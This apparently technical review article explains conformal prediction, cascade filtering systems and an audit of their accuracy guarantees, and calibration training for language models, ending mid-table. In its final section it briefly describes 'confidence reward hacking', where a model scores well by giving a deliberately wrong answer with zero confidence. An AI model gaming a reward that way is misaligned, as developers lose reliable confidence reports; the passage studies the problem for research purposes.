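The corrected ranges were typically 4 to 10 times as wide as the old ones. Hobor and colleagues report that the correction q was typically between 2 and 5, and describe this as widening the ranges two to five times, but their formula adds q times the full width of the old range on each side of the model's best estimate. With q = 3, an estimate of 20 percent with a range of 18 to 22 becomes a range of 8 to 32. The wider range reflects the model's uncertainty, but it may be too vague to act on.

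Some of that width probably comes from small calibration sets. Hobor and colleagues calibrated each combination separately, with at most 30 questions. With 30 questions, k is 30 at the 95 percent level, so the question with the largest error determines the correction for all the others. They recommend at least 15 calibration questions, but a 95 percent guarantee requires at least 19. Using the largest of 15 scores guarantees only 15/16, or 93.75 percent, coverage.

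A consistent bias makes the ranges wider still. On the American health survey, the models' median estimate was 18 percent and the true median was 40 percent. A correction that extends both ends equally has to raise the top enough to include the true value, and it then lowers the bottom by the same amount, even though the true value is seldom down there. Romano and colleagues also give a version that corrects each end separately, based on the misses at that end. A company that knows its model tends to guess low should probably use that version, although each end then needs enough calibration questions of its own.

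### What the guarantee means for a single question

Because the guarantee is marginal, it doesn't tell a user how reliable the range is for one unusual question. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who predicts how far a drug will lower each patient's blood pressure. The doctor's 95 percent ranges could be wrong for every patient under 25 and still meet the guarantee, as long as they are right often enough for older patients.

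It would be better to have 95 percent coverage for every patient, or 90 percent for every question, but no method can guarantee this without making assumptions about the data, unless its ranges are useless. For any question and any number, however absurd, there could be a second world identical to ours except that the absurd number is the true answer to that question and to ones almost identical to it. The calibration set almost certainly contains none of those questions, so it looks the same in both worlds, and the method returns the same range. In the second world, that range has to contain the absurd number at least 90 percent of the time, so it has to do so in our world too. The same argument applies to every number, so the range has to be too wide to be useful.

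The same argument works for every number, so the method must include each possible value at least 90 percent of the time. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) states the theorem in this form, while Barber and colleagues state that the ranges have infinite average length. The theorem assumes that the same question almost never comes up twice, which is roughly true of questions in ordinary language. According to *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025), researchers have proved similar limits for estimating an average or a median in each individual case.

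A weaker demand is that coverage should hold within every group that makes up at least a tenth of the patients, however the group is defined. A crude way to achieve this at 95 percent is to give everyone a 99.5 percent range. Even if all the misses fall on the same tenth of patients, that group has a miss rate of 5 percent. Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do substantially better. If the errors follow a bell curve, a 99.5 percent range is about 1.4 times as wide as a 95 percent range. It also requires at least 199 calibration cases.

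The demand becomes manageable if the groups are named in advance. The simplest approach is to run the correction separately in each group. Each group then gets its own guarantee, but each needs enough calibration questions. *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) offers a more flexible approach. It shows that the ordinary correction is the same as fitting a single constant to the upper end of the scores, then replaces that constant with a function of chosen features of the question, such as its subject or difficulty. The guarantee extends only to the features chosen.

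A coverage guarantee can also fail because of how people use the ranges. A user might receive fifty corrected ranges and act only on the narrowest ones, a selection the calibration didn't account for. If narrow ranges miss more often than wide ones, fewer than 90 percent of the ranges the user acts on will contain the true value.

### Questions that differ from the calibration set

Exchangeability fails when users ask different kinds of questions from those in the calibration set. For example, Moon's corrected confidence values stopped working when applied to a different trivia set.

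If someone knows how the mix of questions has changed, a program can sometimes compensate by reweighting the calibration set. If hard questions make up half of that set but 80 percent of what users ask, the program can count each hard question 1.6 times and each easy one 0.4 times when it finds the 90th percentile of the scores. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, explain that this requires the relation between questions and answers to stay the same and the weights to be known or very accurately estimated. A company that forecasts its own sales might meet these conditions, but the operator of a general chatbot probably can't.

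Conditions can also drift while a system is in use. The world may become less predictable, or a vendor may replace the model, which changes the errors even if the questions stay the same. Gibbs and Candès propose adjusting the correction after every answer. The program keeps a working miss rate α_t, which it uses in place of α to build the next range, and updates it by

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t)

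where err_t is 1 if the last range missed and 0 if it didn't. They set γ to 0.005. For 90 percent ranges, each hit then raises the working miss rate by 0.0005, which makes the next range slightly narrower. Each miss lowers it by 0.0045, which makes the next range wider. The two balance at nine hits for every miss.

This method, adaptive conformal inference, has a long-run guarantee that doesn't require exchangeability. If α_t falls below 0, the program returns an infinite range, which can't miss, so α_t goes up again. If α_t rises above 1, the program returns an empty range, which always misses, so α_t comes down. Because α_t can't go far below 0 or far above 1, the share of misses has to approach the target over time. For 90 percent ranges that start at α_t = 0.1, the share of misses after T questions is within (0.9 + γ)/(γT) of 10 percent.

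With γ = 0.005, that guarantee is weak at first. It allows the miss rate to be 18 percentage points off target after 1,000 questions and 1.8 points off after 10,000. Raising γ to 0.05 tightens the limit to 1.9 points after 1,000 questions but makes the ranges unstable. Starting from a working miss rate of 0.1, three misses in a row would make the next range infinite.

Gibbs and Candès tested the adaptive method on daily stock market volatility, using a standard forecasting model that they refitted to the last five years of prices. With an ordinary correction, ranges for the mortgage company Fannie Mae did not keep their promised coverage during the 2008 financial crisis. Over two-year periods, the adaptive ranges' coverage differed from 90 percent by about as much as chance alone would produce. The paper plots four of the 12 stocks tested, chosen because the ordinary method clearly failed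 on them, but the adaptive method did well on all 12.

A year later, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) gave a version that adapts to the size of the shift, with bounds on coverage over shorter periods. The earlier analysis gave such bounds only if the user knew the size of the shift, the data followed a particular random process, and the forecasting model stayed fixed.

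Adaptive methods need the true answer soon after each prediction. A program that forecasts share prices gets it the next day, but someone who asks a chatbot about the world in 2035 can't supply it for years, and many users never report whether a range was right. The guarantee is also still an average, but over time, so months with few misses can offset a month with too many.

### Removing doubtful claims from a text

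Conformal methods also work for written answers. A program can split an answer into separate claims and delete the doubtful ones. The target might be that 80 percent of the edited answers contain no false claims.

To find the cut-off, the program needs calibration prompts whose answers someone has checked claim by claim. It gives every claim an uncertainty score, for instance from the probabilities the model assigned to its words. For each answer, it records the lowest uncertainty score among the false claims, since any cut-off below that score removes all of them. It then sets one cut-off low enough for 80 percent of the calibration answers, counting the new answer in the total as before. The proof is the same ranking argument.

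A single cut-off for all subjects produces the failure that Barber and colleagues warn about. Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*, measured it on eight kinds of text, with 300 answers of each kind. They also tried a method that adapts to the prompt. It trains a small network on part of the calibration data to predict how strict the cut-off should be for a given prompt, rescales the scores accordingly, and then runs the ordinary correction on the rest of the calibration data. These are the shares of answers without a false claim for Gemma-3 12B, for five of the eight subjects:

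| Subject | One cut-off for all | Adapted to the prompt | Separate cut-off per subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artworks | 65.1% | 81.2% | 80.0% |
| Events | 74.0% | 77.7% | 79.4% |
| Biographies | 75.4% | 79.8% | 79.7% |
| Inventions | 86.1% | 80.1% | 79.3% |
| Movies | 87.7% | 80.0% | 80.2% |

With one cut-off for all eight subjects, an average of 80 percent of answers were free of false claims, as promised, but more than a third of the answers about artworks still contained one. The average gap between a subject's result and the target was 6.45 points. Adapting the cut-off to the prompt reduced the gap to 0.85 points, and using a separate cut-off for each subject reduced it to 0.50. The adaptive method did this without subject labels, which makes it attractive for a system whose users don't label their questions. Its guarantee covers only the overall average, though, so the smaller gaps seen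 in this test might not hold for other subjects.

The results are averages over 100 random splits of the data. For most subjects, the adaptive method's results varied by 5 or 6 points between splits. Much of that is chance, because each subject had only about 90 test answers per split, enough on its own to cause about 4 points of variation.

All of these methods delete a lot of text. For Gemma, both the single cut-off and the adaptive one removed around 80 to 90 percent of the claims, including about 80 percent of the correct ones, and left about five claims per answer. Yet only about 14 percent of Gemma's claims seem to have been false, judging by how a random ranking scored. The uncertainty scores are poor at telling true claims from false ones, so the program has to delete most of the text to remove enough of the false ones. Even then, one in five edited answers contains an error. A better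 uncertainty score would keep more of the text but would not change the guarantee.

The guarantee is also relative to GPT-4o's labels of which claims were true. Rubashevskii and colleagues checked 40 of these labels against human judgement. Most of the disagreements were correct claims that GPT-4o had marked as false, which makes the filter stricter than necessary. Forty claims are too few to estimate reliably how often GPT-4o marked false claims as true.

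### When the model never produces the right answer

A system can also return several candidate answers, with the promise that at least one is right 90 percent of the time. It asks the model the same question many times and keeps the answers whose confidence scores are above a cut-off chosen using calibration questions. A doctor might find a short list of possible diagnoses more useful than a single doubtful one.

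But a list can only contain answers that the model produced. A numerical range can always be made wide enough to include the truth, whereas no cut-off helps if the right answer isn't among the candidates. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees*, use the calibration questions to estimate the lowest miss rate that a system can promise. If the model fails to produce a right answer to 25 of 99 calibration questions, even after 20 attempts at each, the lowest miss rate is about 25 percent. The system should then tell a user who asks for 90 percent that it can't reach that level. (Strictly, the limit here is 26 percent, because the proof has to count the new question as a possible failure. Li and colleagues leave that out of their formula for the limit, which hardly matters with the 2,000 calibration questions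 they used.)

The tests used six sets of questions, including medical and financial ones, and five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Coverage usually fell short of the request when the requested miss rate was below the limit, and matched or exceeded it when the rate was above the limit. More attempts per question lowered the limit, but each extra attempt lowered it by less than the one before.

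By default, Li and colleagues counted a candidate as correct if a language model that compares sentences scored its wording as similar enough to the reference answer. This standard is loose enough that a wrong date in an otherwise identical sentence could easily pass. In *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) similarly object that guarantees of this kind may let through incomplete or misleading answers when the standard is looser.

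The lowest achievable miss rate applies to a whole collection of questions, so it doesn't show which ones the model can't answer. Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen*, deal with this by adding an "everything else" entry to the list of candidates when necessary, meaning that the right answer may be something the model hasn't produced. A list with this entry can't be wrong, so the system can meet any requested level, but the user learns very little from it. They therefore try to include the entry as rarely as possible.

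To decide when to include it, the program estimates the chance that another attempt would produce a new answer. It uses the Good–Turing estimate, an old statistical method that divides the number of answers that appeared exactly once by the number of attempts. If ten attempts at a maths problem give 42 six times, 48 twice, and two other answers once each, the estimate is 2/10, or 20 percent. Noorani and colleagues also derive a formula for how much one more attempt would reduce this estimate. The formula doubles the number of answers that appeared exactly twice and divides the result by the square of the number of attempts, which here gives 2 × 1/100, or 2 percentage points. The program stops asking when the expected reduction is small, so that it uses its attempts where they help most.

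On 300 school maths problems from the GSM8K test, with a requested level of 95 percent, 16 percent of the lists included "everything else". With the same average number of attempts per problem, two earlier methods would have needed it in 70 and 61 percent of lists. Noorani and colleagues added this entry to the earlier methods, which weren't designed with one, to allow the comparison. The results varied a lot between random splits of the data, with a standard deviation of 14 points for the new method and 26 for one of the old ones.

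This approach has trouble when a model is consistently wrong. If all ten attempts give the same wrong answer, the Good–Turing estimate is zero, and the question looks as safe as one the model always gets right. Calibration still protects the coverage because it compares the candidates with the true answers. But if more than 10 percent of the calibration questions are like this, a 90 percent guarantee forces the program to add "everything else" to every list, which achieves the promised coverage but gives the user almost no information.

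### Conformal abstention

A user who wants one answer or none needs a rule for abstaining. Xu and colleagues apply the conformal recipe to a model's uncertainty about its own answers. Their method sorts the uncertainty scores from the n calibration questions, uses the k-th lowest as a cut-off, and answers a new question only if the model's uncertainty is no higher than that. By the same ranking argument as before, the chance of answering is k/(n + 1).

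This guarantees how often the model answers, but the user asked for a level of accuracy. Xu and colleagues therefore derive a lower bound on accuracy from three quantities: the share of questions the model answers, the share it would get right if it answered everything, and the share of those right answers that the cut-off keeps. For example, if a model gets 500 of 999 calibration questions right, and the cut-off lets it answer half of the questions and keeps 400 of the 500 right answers, the bound is just under 80 percent.

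The bound is less rigorous than the guarantee on the answer rate, because it assumes the model is exactly as accurate on all questions as on the calibration questions. With 999 calibration questions, the standard error of the measured accuracy is about 1.6 percentage points, so the bound is only slightly uncertain. With 99, the standard error is 5 points, and the true accuracy could easily be below the bound.

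In Xu and colleagues' experiments, Gemma-3 4B's answer rate and accuracy both stayed above their bounds on a set of simple factual questions. They then improved the uncertainty score by measuring how strongly the layers that store factual knowledge change the model's internal state as it answers. With this score, accuracy among the answered questions averaged 75 percent over six data sets, the best of the methods they compared.

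A user who asks for 90 percent would need a stricter cut-off and would get fewer answers. The bound may never reach 90 percent if the model makes too many mistakes even when it is most confident. Trying different cut-offs on the same calibration questions until the bound looks good enough weakens the guarantee, because the chosen cut-off may have passed by luck.

Xu and colleagues point out that some other conformal methods for abstention limit the chance that the model both answers and is wrong. A system can meet this limit by rarely answering, even if its answers are often wrong. With a limit of 10 percent, it could answer only one question in five and get half of those wrong.

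## Do data systems that promise an accuracy target keep it?

Some do, but two well-known systems, LOTUS and ScaleDoc, miss their targets far more often than they promise. These systems filter large tables with a language model. Suppose a company has 10,000 product reviews and wants a list of the ones that complain about delivery. A strong model could read them all, but that is expensive, so the user accepts a few mistakes and sets three numbers:

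- a precision target, the share of listed reviews that must really be complaints
- a recall target, the share of all complaints that must be on the list
- a failure probability δ, the accepted chance that the list misses either target

With both targets at 95 percent and δ at 5 percent, at least 19 runs in 20 should produce a list that meets both. This promise is stricter than the usual conformal one, which holds only on average over calibration sets, because δ limits how often an unlucky sample can lead to a list that misses a target. An item counts as a "complaint" if the strong model (the oracle) labels it as one, rightly or wrongly.

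### How a cascade works

To save money, these systems use a model cascade. A cheap model first gives every review a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be a complaint. The system then applies two thresholds, for example 0.2 and 0.9:

| Score from the cheap model | Reviews | Complaints among them | What the system does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 or more | 700 | 665 | Lists them all |
| From 0.2 up to 0.9 | 1,800 | 295 | Asks the oracle model about each |
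| Below 0.2 | 7,500 | 40 | Drops them all |

The list contains 700 + 295 = 995 reviews, of which 960 are complaints, so its precision is 96.5 percent. The table holds 1,000 complaints, so recall is 96 percent. The oracle model read 1,800 reviews instead of 10,000.

Liskowski (2026) explains in *Streaming Model Cascades for Semantic SQL* that the upper threshold mainly controls precision and the lower one controls recall. Raising the lower threshold to 0.3 might save calls to the oracle model for another 600 reviews. But if 20 of those reviews are complaints, recall drops to 94 percent and the list misses its target.

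The number of complaints in each row is unknown, so the system has to use the oracle model to label a sample, estimate precision and recall from that sample, and choose thresholds. Whether it meets its accuracy target depends on how well it does this.

### From SUPG to BARGAIN

Early cascades picked whatever thresholds looked good on the sample, without allowing for sampling error. When Kang, Gan and colleagues (2020) asked for 90 percent precision in *Approximate Selection with Guarantees using Proxies*, this older approach gave less than 65 percent in over half of the runs.

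Kang and colleagues proposed a method called SUPG. One group of users, biologists with nine months of video of flowering bushes, wanted to find at least 90 percent of the frames that showed a hummingbird. Fewer than one frame in a thousand showed one. SUPG lets the user set a precision target or a recall target, a failure probability, and a limit on calls to the oracle (which could also be a person). It samples likely matches more heavily, because a random sample would contain almost no hummingbirds, and leaves a safety margin when it picks its single threshold. It doesn't handle both targets at once, because they found that meeting both could take an unlimited number of oracle calls.

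LOTUS, described in *Semantic Operators* (2024), extends SUPG to two thresholds and promises to meet both targets together. It splits the allowed failure probability, δ, equally between them. Its tests used 90 percent targets and a δ of 20 percent by default, so a user who kept those settings would accept a miss in one run out of five.

ScaleDoc trains a small network for each new question to use as the cheap model. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) say in *ScaleDoc* that the system's thresholds guarantee the accuracy the user asks for. The underlying guarantee is for the F1 score, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R).

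SUPG and LOTUS both calculate their safety margins from the normal distribution. This approximation is accurate for very large samples, but cascades are meant to label few records. Zeighami, Shankar and Parameswaran (2025), in *Cut Costs, Not Accuracy*, found cases where SUPG missed its target more than 75 percent of the time with δ, the allowed failure rate, set to 10 percent. Their method, BARGAIN, has a guarantee that holds for samples of any size. The guarantee originally covered one target at a time, but code added in June 2026 covers precision and recall together.

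### The audit

*ACTIS* (Marchant, Borovica-Gajic and colleagues, 2026) tested these promises in November 2026 on 23 filtering tasks, from 1,000 court opinions to 973,085 images, with the oracle's label on every record. Most tasks had two alternative cheap models, GPT-5.6-luna and the much smaller Llama-3.2-1B, which made 42 benchmarks in total. On each benchmark, every system chose its thresholds 1,000 times, with a new random sample each time, and the study counted how often it missed its accuracy target.

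They recorded a failure only when chance couldn't plausibly explain the number of misses. With δ at 5 percent, that takes about 65 misses in 1,000 runs. These are the shares of benchmarks on which each system failed at that δ:

| Target | LOTUS | ScaleDoc | BARGAIN | ACTIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 71.4% | 16.7% | 0% | 0% |
| 80% | 76.2% | 28.6% | 0% | 0% |
| 90% | 83.3% | 50.0% | 0% | 0% |
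| 95% | 90.5% | 64.3% | 0% | 0% |

ACTIS is Marchant and colleagues' own method. They judged ScaleDoc on its F1 score and the others on precision and recall together.

At the 95 percent target, LOTUS failed on 38 of the 42 benchmarks, and few of those failures were close. On those benchmarks, it missed the target in an average of 86 percent of runs, although the user had allowed misses in only 5 percent. The lower of its precision and recall had a median of 60 percent and a minimum of 19 percent. ScaleDoc's median F1 score was 94.5 percent, so many of its misses were small, but its lowest score was 9 percent.

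With a 90 percent target and a δ of 10 percent, LOTUS failed on 83.3 percent of benchmarks, and on those it missed the target in 92 percent of runs. On most of them, its miss rate would clearly also exceed the 20 percent that LOTUS allows by default. The audit let LOTUS label 10 percent of each table, while the tests in *Semantic Operators* used 0.01 percent, with a minimum of 100 records, so a shortage of data doesn't explain the failures.

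Marchant and colleagues have an interest in the outcome because they propose a replacement. They also rewrote LOTUS's threshold search to make it faster, which could have introduced an error. But they ran ScaleDoc's published code, released their own code and data, and reported no failures for BARGAIN, their main competitor.

### Why the thresholds fail

Marchant and colleagues read the papers and looked briefly at the code of LOTUS and ScaleDoc. They list several likely causes but didn't measure how much each contributes.

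One problem is that a system tries many thresholds and, among those that seem to pass, keeps the one that needs the least computation. Suppose 50 thresholds are all slightly too lax, and each has a 5 percent chance of passing by luck. If they were independent, the chance that at least one passes would be 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92 percent. Neighbouring thresholds share most of their data, so the real figure is lower, but it can easily be well above 5 percent. ScaleDoc doesn't correct for this. Its threshold search doesn't take δ as an input, so lowering δ from 10 percent to 1 percent doesn't make the search any stricter. Over all four targets, ScaleDoc failed in 33.9 percent of cases with δ at 10 percent and 53.0 percent with δ at 1 percent.

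The normal approximation also fails on short runs of successes. LOTUS estimates the spread of its data from the sample, so if the ten highest-scoring sampled records are all matches, the estimated spread is zero. The safety margin is then zero too, as if precision were known to be exactly 100 percent. But records with a true precision of 80 percent produce ten matches in a row about 11 percent of the time. When matches are rare, the sample may contain only short runs.

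LOTUS's released code also seems to contain a plainer mistake. It deliberately oversamples high-scoring records, so each sampled record needs a weight to correct for this, but the precision step leaves the weights out. Suppose half the records above a threshold have 99 percent precision and the other half have 81 percent, so the true precision is 90 percent. If the sample draws three times as many records from the better half, the unweighted estimate is 94.5 percent.

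Systems that tune as they go look at the data repeatedly, which raises their chance of error unless they correct for it. A standard two-sided test with a 5 percent error rate gives a false alarm about 19 percent of the time if someone checks it after each of ten equal batches, and the rate keeps rising with more looks. SUPG-IT, Liskowski's method for the data company Snowflake, updates its thresholds after every batch. Marchant and colleagues object that it doesn't correct for the repeated looks, though they didn't include it in the audit. SUPG-IT also splits a table among workers that each tune separately. Liskowski notes that the chances of failure add up across workers, so with 20 workers and a δ of 5 percent each, the total reaches 100 percent and the combined bound guarantees nothing.

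### A test in which LOTUS did well

*Semantic Operators* reports that LOTUS's guarantees hold across repeated trials, and the results in *Cascadeability and the Realization Gap* (Hou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) seem to support this. Hou, Zhao and colleagues ran three of the systems 100 times on each of ten filtering tasks, with a 95 percent target and a δ of 5 percent. LOTUS met the target in 982 of its 1,000 runs, BARGAIN in 988 and ScaleDoc in 850.

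But Hou and colleagues set a target for overall accuracy, the share of all records that the system labels correctly. Such a target can be much easier to meet. If 1 percent of reviews are complaints, a system that returns an empty list of complaints is 99 percent accurate but has a recall of zero. They saw a milder version of this. When a tenth of the records matched, F1 scores differed by more than 20 points between systems, even though the accuracy of LOTUS and BARGAIN barely changed with the share of matches.

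LOTUS also has no accuracy target, so Hou and colleagues had to add one, using a formula that includes the sampling weights. Their result is good evidence that LOTUS's general approach can work, but little evidence about the released code that users run with precision and recall targets. Even the adapted version met the target in only 87 of 100 runs on the smallest task, a set of 489 legal contracts. The labelled sample was a tenth of that set, or 49 contracts, and the normal approximation is least reliable on samples that small.

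Their most useful experiment kept ScaleDoc's cheap model and changed only how thresholds were chosen. The number of successful runs rose from 850 to 956 with an adapted version of LOTUS's method, and to 989 with BARGAIN's. So most of ScaleDoc's failures in this test came from its choice of thresholds, and a bad cheap model doesn't have to make a system miss its accuracy target. But BARGAIN's more cautious thresholds reduced the share of records settled without the oracle model from 51 percent to 21 percent.

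### A test that allows repeated looks

BARGAIN can check its results after every label because it uses an anytime-valid test. This test works like a series of bets, and its error rate holds no matter how often BARGAIN checks.

Suppose a program wants to show that more than 95 percent of the reviews above some threshold are complaints. It starts with $1 and bets against a sceptic who thinks the share is 95 percent or less. Before each new label it picks a stake λ, and the label then multiplies its money by

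1 + λ(Z − 0.95)

where Z is 1 for a complaint and 0 for anything else. With λ = 0.5, a complaint raises the program's money by 2.5 percent and any other review cuts it by 47.5 percent. If the true share is exactly 95 percent, the gains and losses balance on average. If it is lower, the program loses on average. When the sceptic is right, then, no way of choosing stakes makes an expected profit.

Suppose the program stops as soon as it has $20. If the sceptic is right, the program's expected money at that point is at most the $1 it started with. A chance of more than 5 percent of reaching $20 would push that expectation above 0.05 × $20 = $1, so the chance is at most 5 percent, no matter how many labels the program buys or when it stops. In general, if the sceptic is right, the chance of ever reaching 1/α dollars is at most α.

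The number of labels needed depends heavily on how far the true share is above the target. With well-chosen stakes, it takes about 250 labels to reach $20 if the true share is 98 percent, but about 2,700 if it is 96 percent. Proving that a threshold meets the target therefore takes a great many labels when it only just does, and a sound system will often use a safer threshold that sends more records to the oracle model.

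### Trying many thresholds safely

Betting solves the problem of repeated looks, but the program still has many thresholds to try. The textbook correction divides the error rate by the number of attempts. ACTIS has 50 lower and 500 upper thresholds, or 25,000 pairs, so the bet on each pair would have to turn $1 into $500,000 instead of $20. That would take more than four times as many labels.

ACTIS mostly avoids this with fixed-sequence testing. It starts with the safest lower threshold, which drops nothing and so has 100 percent recall. It then tests higher thresholds in order and stops at the first that fails the test. Recall can only fall as the threshold rises, so all the thresholds that miss the target come at the end of the sequence. ACTIS can choose one of these only if it wrongly passes the first of them. That is one test, so the chance of a bad choice doesn't grow with the number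 of thresholds.

The upper thresholds work the same way, but from the strictest down. But precision also depends on the lower threshold, so ACTIS still divides the error rate for precision by 50. With δ at 5 percent, split equally between the two targets, the program needs $40 to accept a lower threshold and $2,000 to accept an upper one.

The default version of ACTIS replaces the bets with a related test that uses a normal approximation. It does this because, like SUPG, it samples likely matches more heavily, and the resulting large weights would force the bets to be tiny. Marchant and colleagues added safeguards against lucky streaks, including an exact check on the number of errors in the sample. Without these safeguards, ACTIS failed on three of the 42 benchmarks at the 95 percent target. With them, it had no failures in testing, but the default version has no proof for small samples.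 A slower version, ACTIS-U, has such a proof because it samples at random and uses real bets.

### What a sound guarantee costs

A system can always keep its promise by sending every record to the oracle model, so keeping it is only useful if the system also saves calls. Here are the shares of records sent to the oracle model on some of the audit's benchmarks, with 95 percent targets and a δ of 5 percent. The "best possible" column shows the share that someone who already knew every label would need to send.

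| Task and cheap model | Records that match | Best possible | ACTIS | BARGAIN | LOTUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet images, ResNet-50 | 0.1% | 0.0% | 19.6% | 100% | 5.1% |
| Jackson images, ResNet-50 | 29% | 35.4% | 45.0% | 81.5% | 25.7% |
| Medical papers, GPT-5.6-luna | 79% | 0.0% | 15.3% | 24.8% | 9.4% |
| Court opinions, GPT-5.6-luna | 65% | 44.5% | 80.2% | 94.0% | 22.3% |
| Reviews, GPT-5.6-luna | 5.9% | 10.2% | 32.8% | 65.3% | 7.4% |
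| Reviews, Llama-3.2-1B | 5.9% | 89.0% | 98.1% | 97.9% | 77.2% |

LOTUS met its accuracy target only on the ImageNet task. In four of the other rows, it made fewer calls than the best possible thresholds need to meet the target, which it could do only by missing the target.

ACTIS needed no more oracle calls than BARGAIN on 39 of the 42 benchmarks. On the 10,000 reviews with GPT-5.6-luna, the whole job cost $1.60 with ACTIS and $2.50 with BARGAIN. With the weak Llama model, the two sound methods sent nearly everything to the oracle model, so the cascade gave the user almost no benefit. Fewer oracle calls don't always lower the total cost. In Hou and colleagues' tests, LOTUS made fewer oracle calls than BARGAIN on all ten tasks but cost more on four of them, because running the cheap model and labelling the sample also cost money.

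A recall target is hardest to guarantee when matches are rare. Suppose only 10 of the 10,000 reviews are complaints. A list that misses one has a recall of 90 percent, so a 95 percent target means finding all ten. If one complaint is among the low-scoring reviews, a random check of 90 percent of them still has a 10 percent chance of missing it. To reduce that chance to 5 percent, the system has to check 95 percent of them, which is almost as much work as checking them all.

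Zeighami and colleagues prove that when there are few matches, no method can guarantee the recall target without either returning many false matches or labelling far more records. On the ImageNet task, where about 50 of 50,000 images match, both BARGAIN and ACTIS-U labelled every image. The default version of ACTIS labelled a fifth, but it relied on its normal approximation and on a cheap model that happened to rank the images very well. For recall targets, BARGAIN also offers a weaker guarantee, which should hold on realistic data but not in the worst case.

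## Can a model be trained to honour the bound in the request?

Training can make a model decline more questions when the user demands more accuracy, but trained models still often miss the requested accuracy. The two main approaches have been to train the model to state how sure it is, so that a program can compare that figure with the user's threshold, or to write the threshold into the training prompts and let the model decide whether to answer. Neither has a guarantee like that of BARGAIN or a conformal correction, so a trained model's bound is still a stated bound.

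### Why rewarding right answers teaches guessing

Developers train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning. The model tries a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the rewarded replies more likely. A right answer usually earns 1 and anything else earns 0. As on benchmarks scored this way, a wrong answer earns no less than declining to answer, so even a guess with a 2 percent chance of being right is worth making. The reward is also the same whether the reply presents its answer as certain or as a guess.

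Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-7B this way on HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require facts from two passages. Accuracy rose from 39.7 to 63.0 percent. They then had the model state its confidence in each answer and sorted the answers into ten groups by confidence. The calibration error, which is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of right answers in each group, was 0.37. A model that always stated 100 percent would have the same error (1 − 0.63 = 0.37), and the trained model's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. So the model apparently gave near-certain confidence for every answer. On six other sets of questions, the training barely changed accuracy but raised the calibration error from 0.40 to 0.46.

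Instructions often fail to undo this habit. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, told 11 models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, that a right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost up to 100. With a 100-point penalty, answering raises the expected score only above 99 percent confidence. On 1,273 medical exam questions, no model declined to answer, although they got between 6 and 36 percent wrong. On harder science questions, the penalty raised the share GPT-4o declined from 5 to 21 percent. Mohamadi and colleagues blame the training rewards for the habit. That seems likely, but the test can't confirm it, because it didn't compare models that differ only in their rewards.

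### An algorithm that exaggerates confidence

Some overconfidence comes from the training algorithm rather than the reward. Many developers use GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), in which the model writes a group of replies to each question. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reply's reward, then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a measure of their spread. Training then makes replies with a positive result more likely and those with a negative result less likely.

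Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, show that the division makes models overconfident when they predict uncertain events. Suppose an event has a 70 percent chance of happening, and the model writes two replies, one giving it 70 percent and the other 90 percent. The reward is the logarithm of the probability that a reply gave to what actually happened. This is a proper scoring rule, so the honest reply should win. Here is the training signal for the 90 percent reply (the 70 percent reply gets the opposite sign):

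| Outcome | Chance | Signal without the division | Signal with the division |
|---|---|---|---|
| The event happens | 70% | +0.13 | +1 |
| It doesn't happen | 30% | −0.55 | −1 |
| Average | | −0.08 | +0.40 |

Without the division, the large loss when the event doesn't happen outweighs the more frequent small gain. The division makes the gain and the loss the same size, so only their frequency matters, and training favours the 90 percent reply. It would favour 99 percent over 90 percent for the same reason. Training therefore pushes the model towards certainty about any event with a better than even chance.

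In Bereket and Leskovec's simulation of 20 kinds of event, GRPO drove every prediction to 1 or 99 percent, the lowest and highest the model could give. They also trained Qwen3-4B on real biology experiments to predict the chance that suppressing a particular gene would strongly affect a cell. The calibration error was 0.29 with standard GRPO and 0.04 without the division. Two other algorithms that don't divide did equally well.

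All four models were right 67 or 68 percent of the time, so a developer who tracked only accuracy wouldn't have noticed the difference. The comparison is slightly unfair to GRPO, because its reward on held-out data began to fall early in training, and stopping then would probably have produced a less extreme model.

### Rewarding honest confidence

Damani and colleagues changed the reward. In their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), the model writes an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. It earns

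reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. With a confidence of 0.9, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one loses 0.81. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward works out as

p² − (q − p)²

The subtracted term is zero when q = p, so the model scores highest by stating its true chance of being right. Its average score is then p², so it also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. For an answer with a 30 percent chance of being right, stating 0.3 scores 0.09 on average, while stating 0.9 scores −0.27.

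A model rewarded only with −(q − c)² could get a perfect score by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, call this confidence reward hacking and show that it can occur on practical data sets. RLCR's formula prevents it by also rewarding right answers, but adding that reward doesn't work with every penalty. If the squared error counts double, a deliberately wrong answer scores higher on average whenever the model's best answer has less than a 50 percent chance of being right. With a logarithmic penalty instead of the squared error, the cut-off is about 65 percent.

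Tan and colleagues also construct safe rewards that penalise slight overconfidence more than slight underconfidence, or the reverse. The trained models tended to lean towards whichever error was penalised less. A developer who cares most about keeping to a 90 percent threshold might prefer a reward that penalises overconfidence more, even though the model would then refuse more often.

RLCR worked well on the kind of question it was trained on:

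| Training | HotpotQA, accuracy | HotpotQA, calibration error | Six other sets, accuracy | Six other sets, calibration error |
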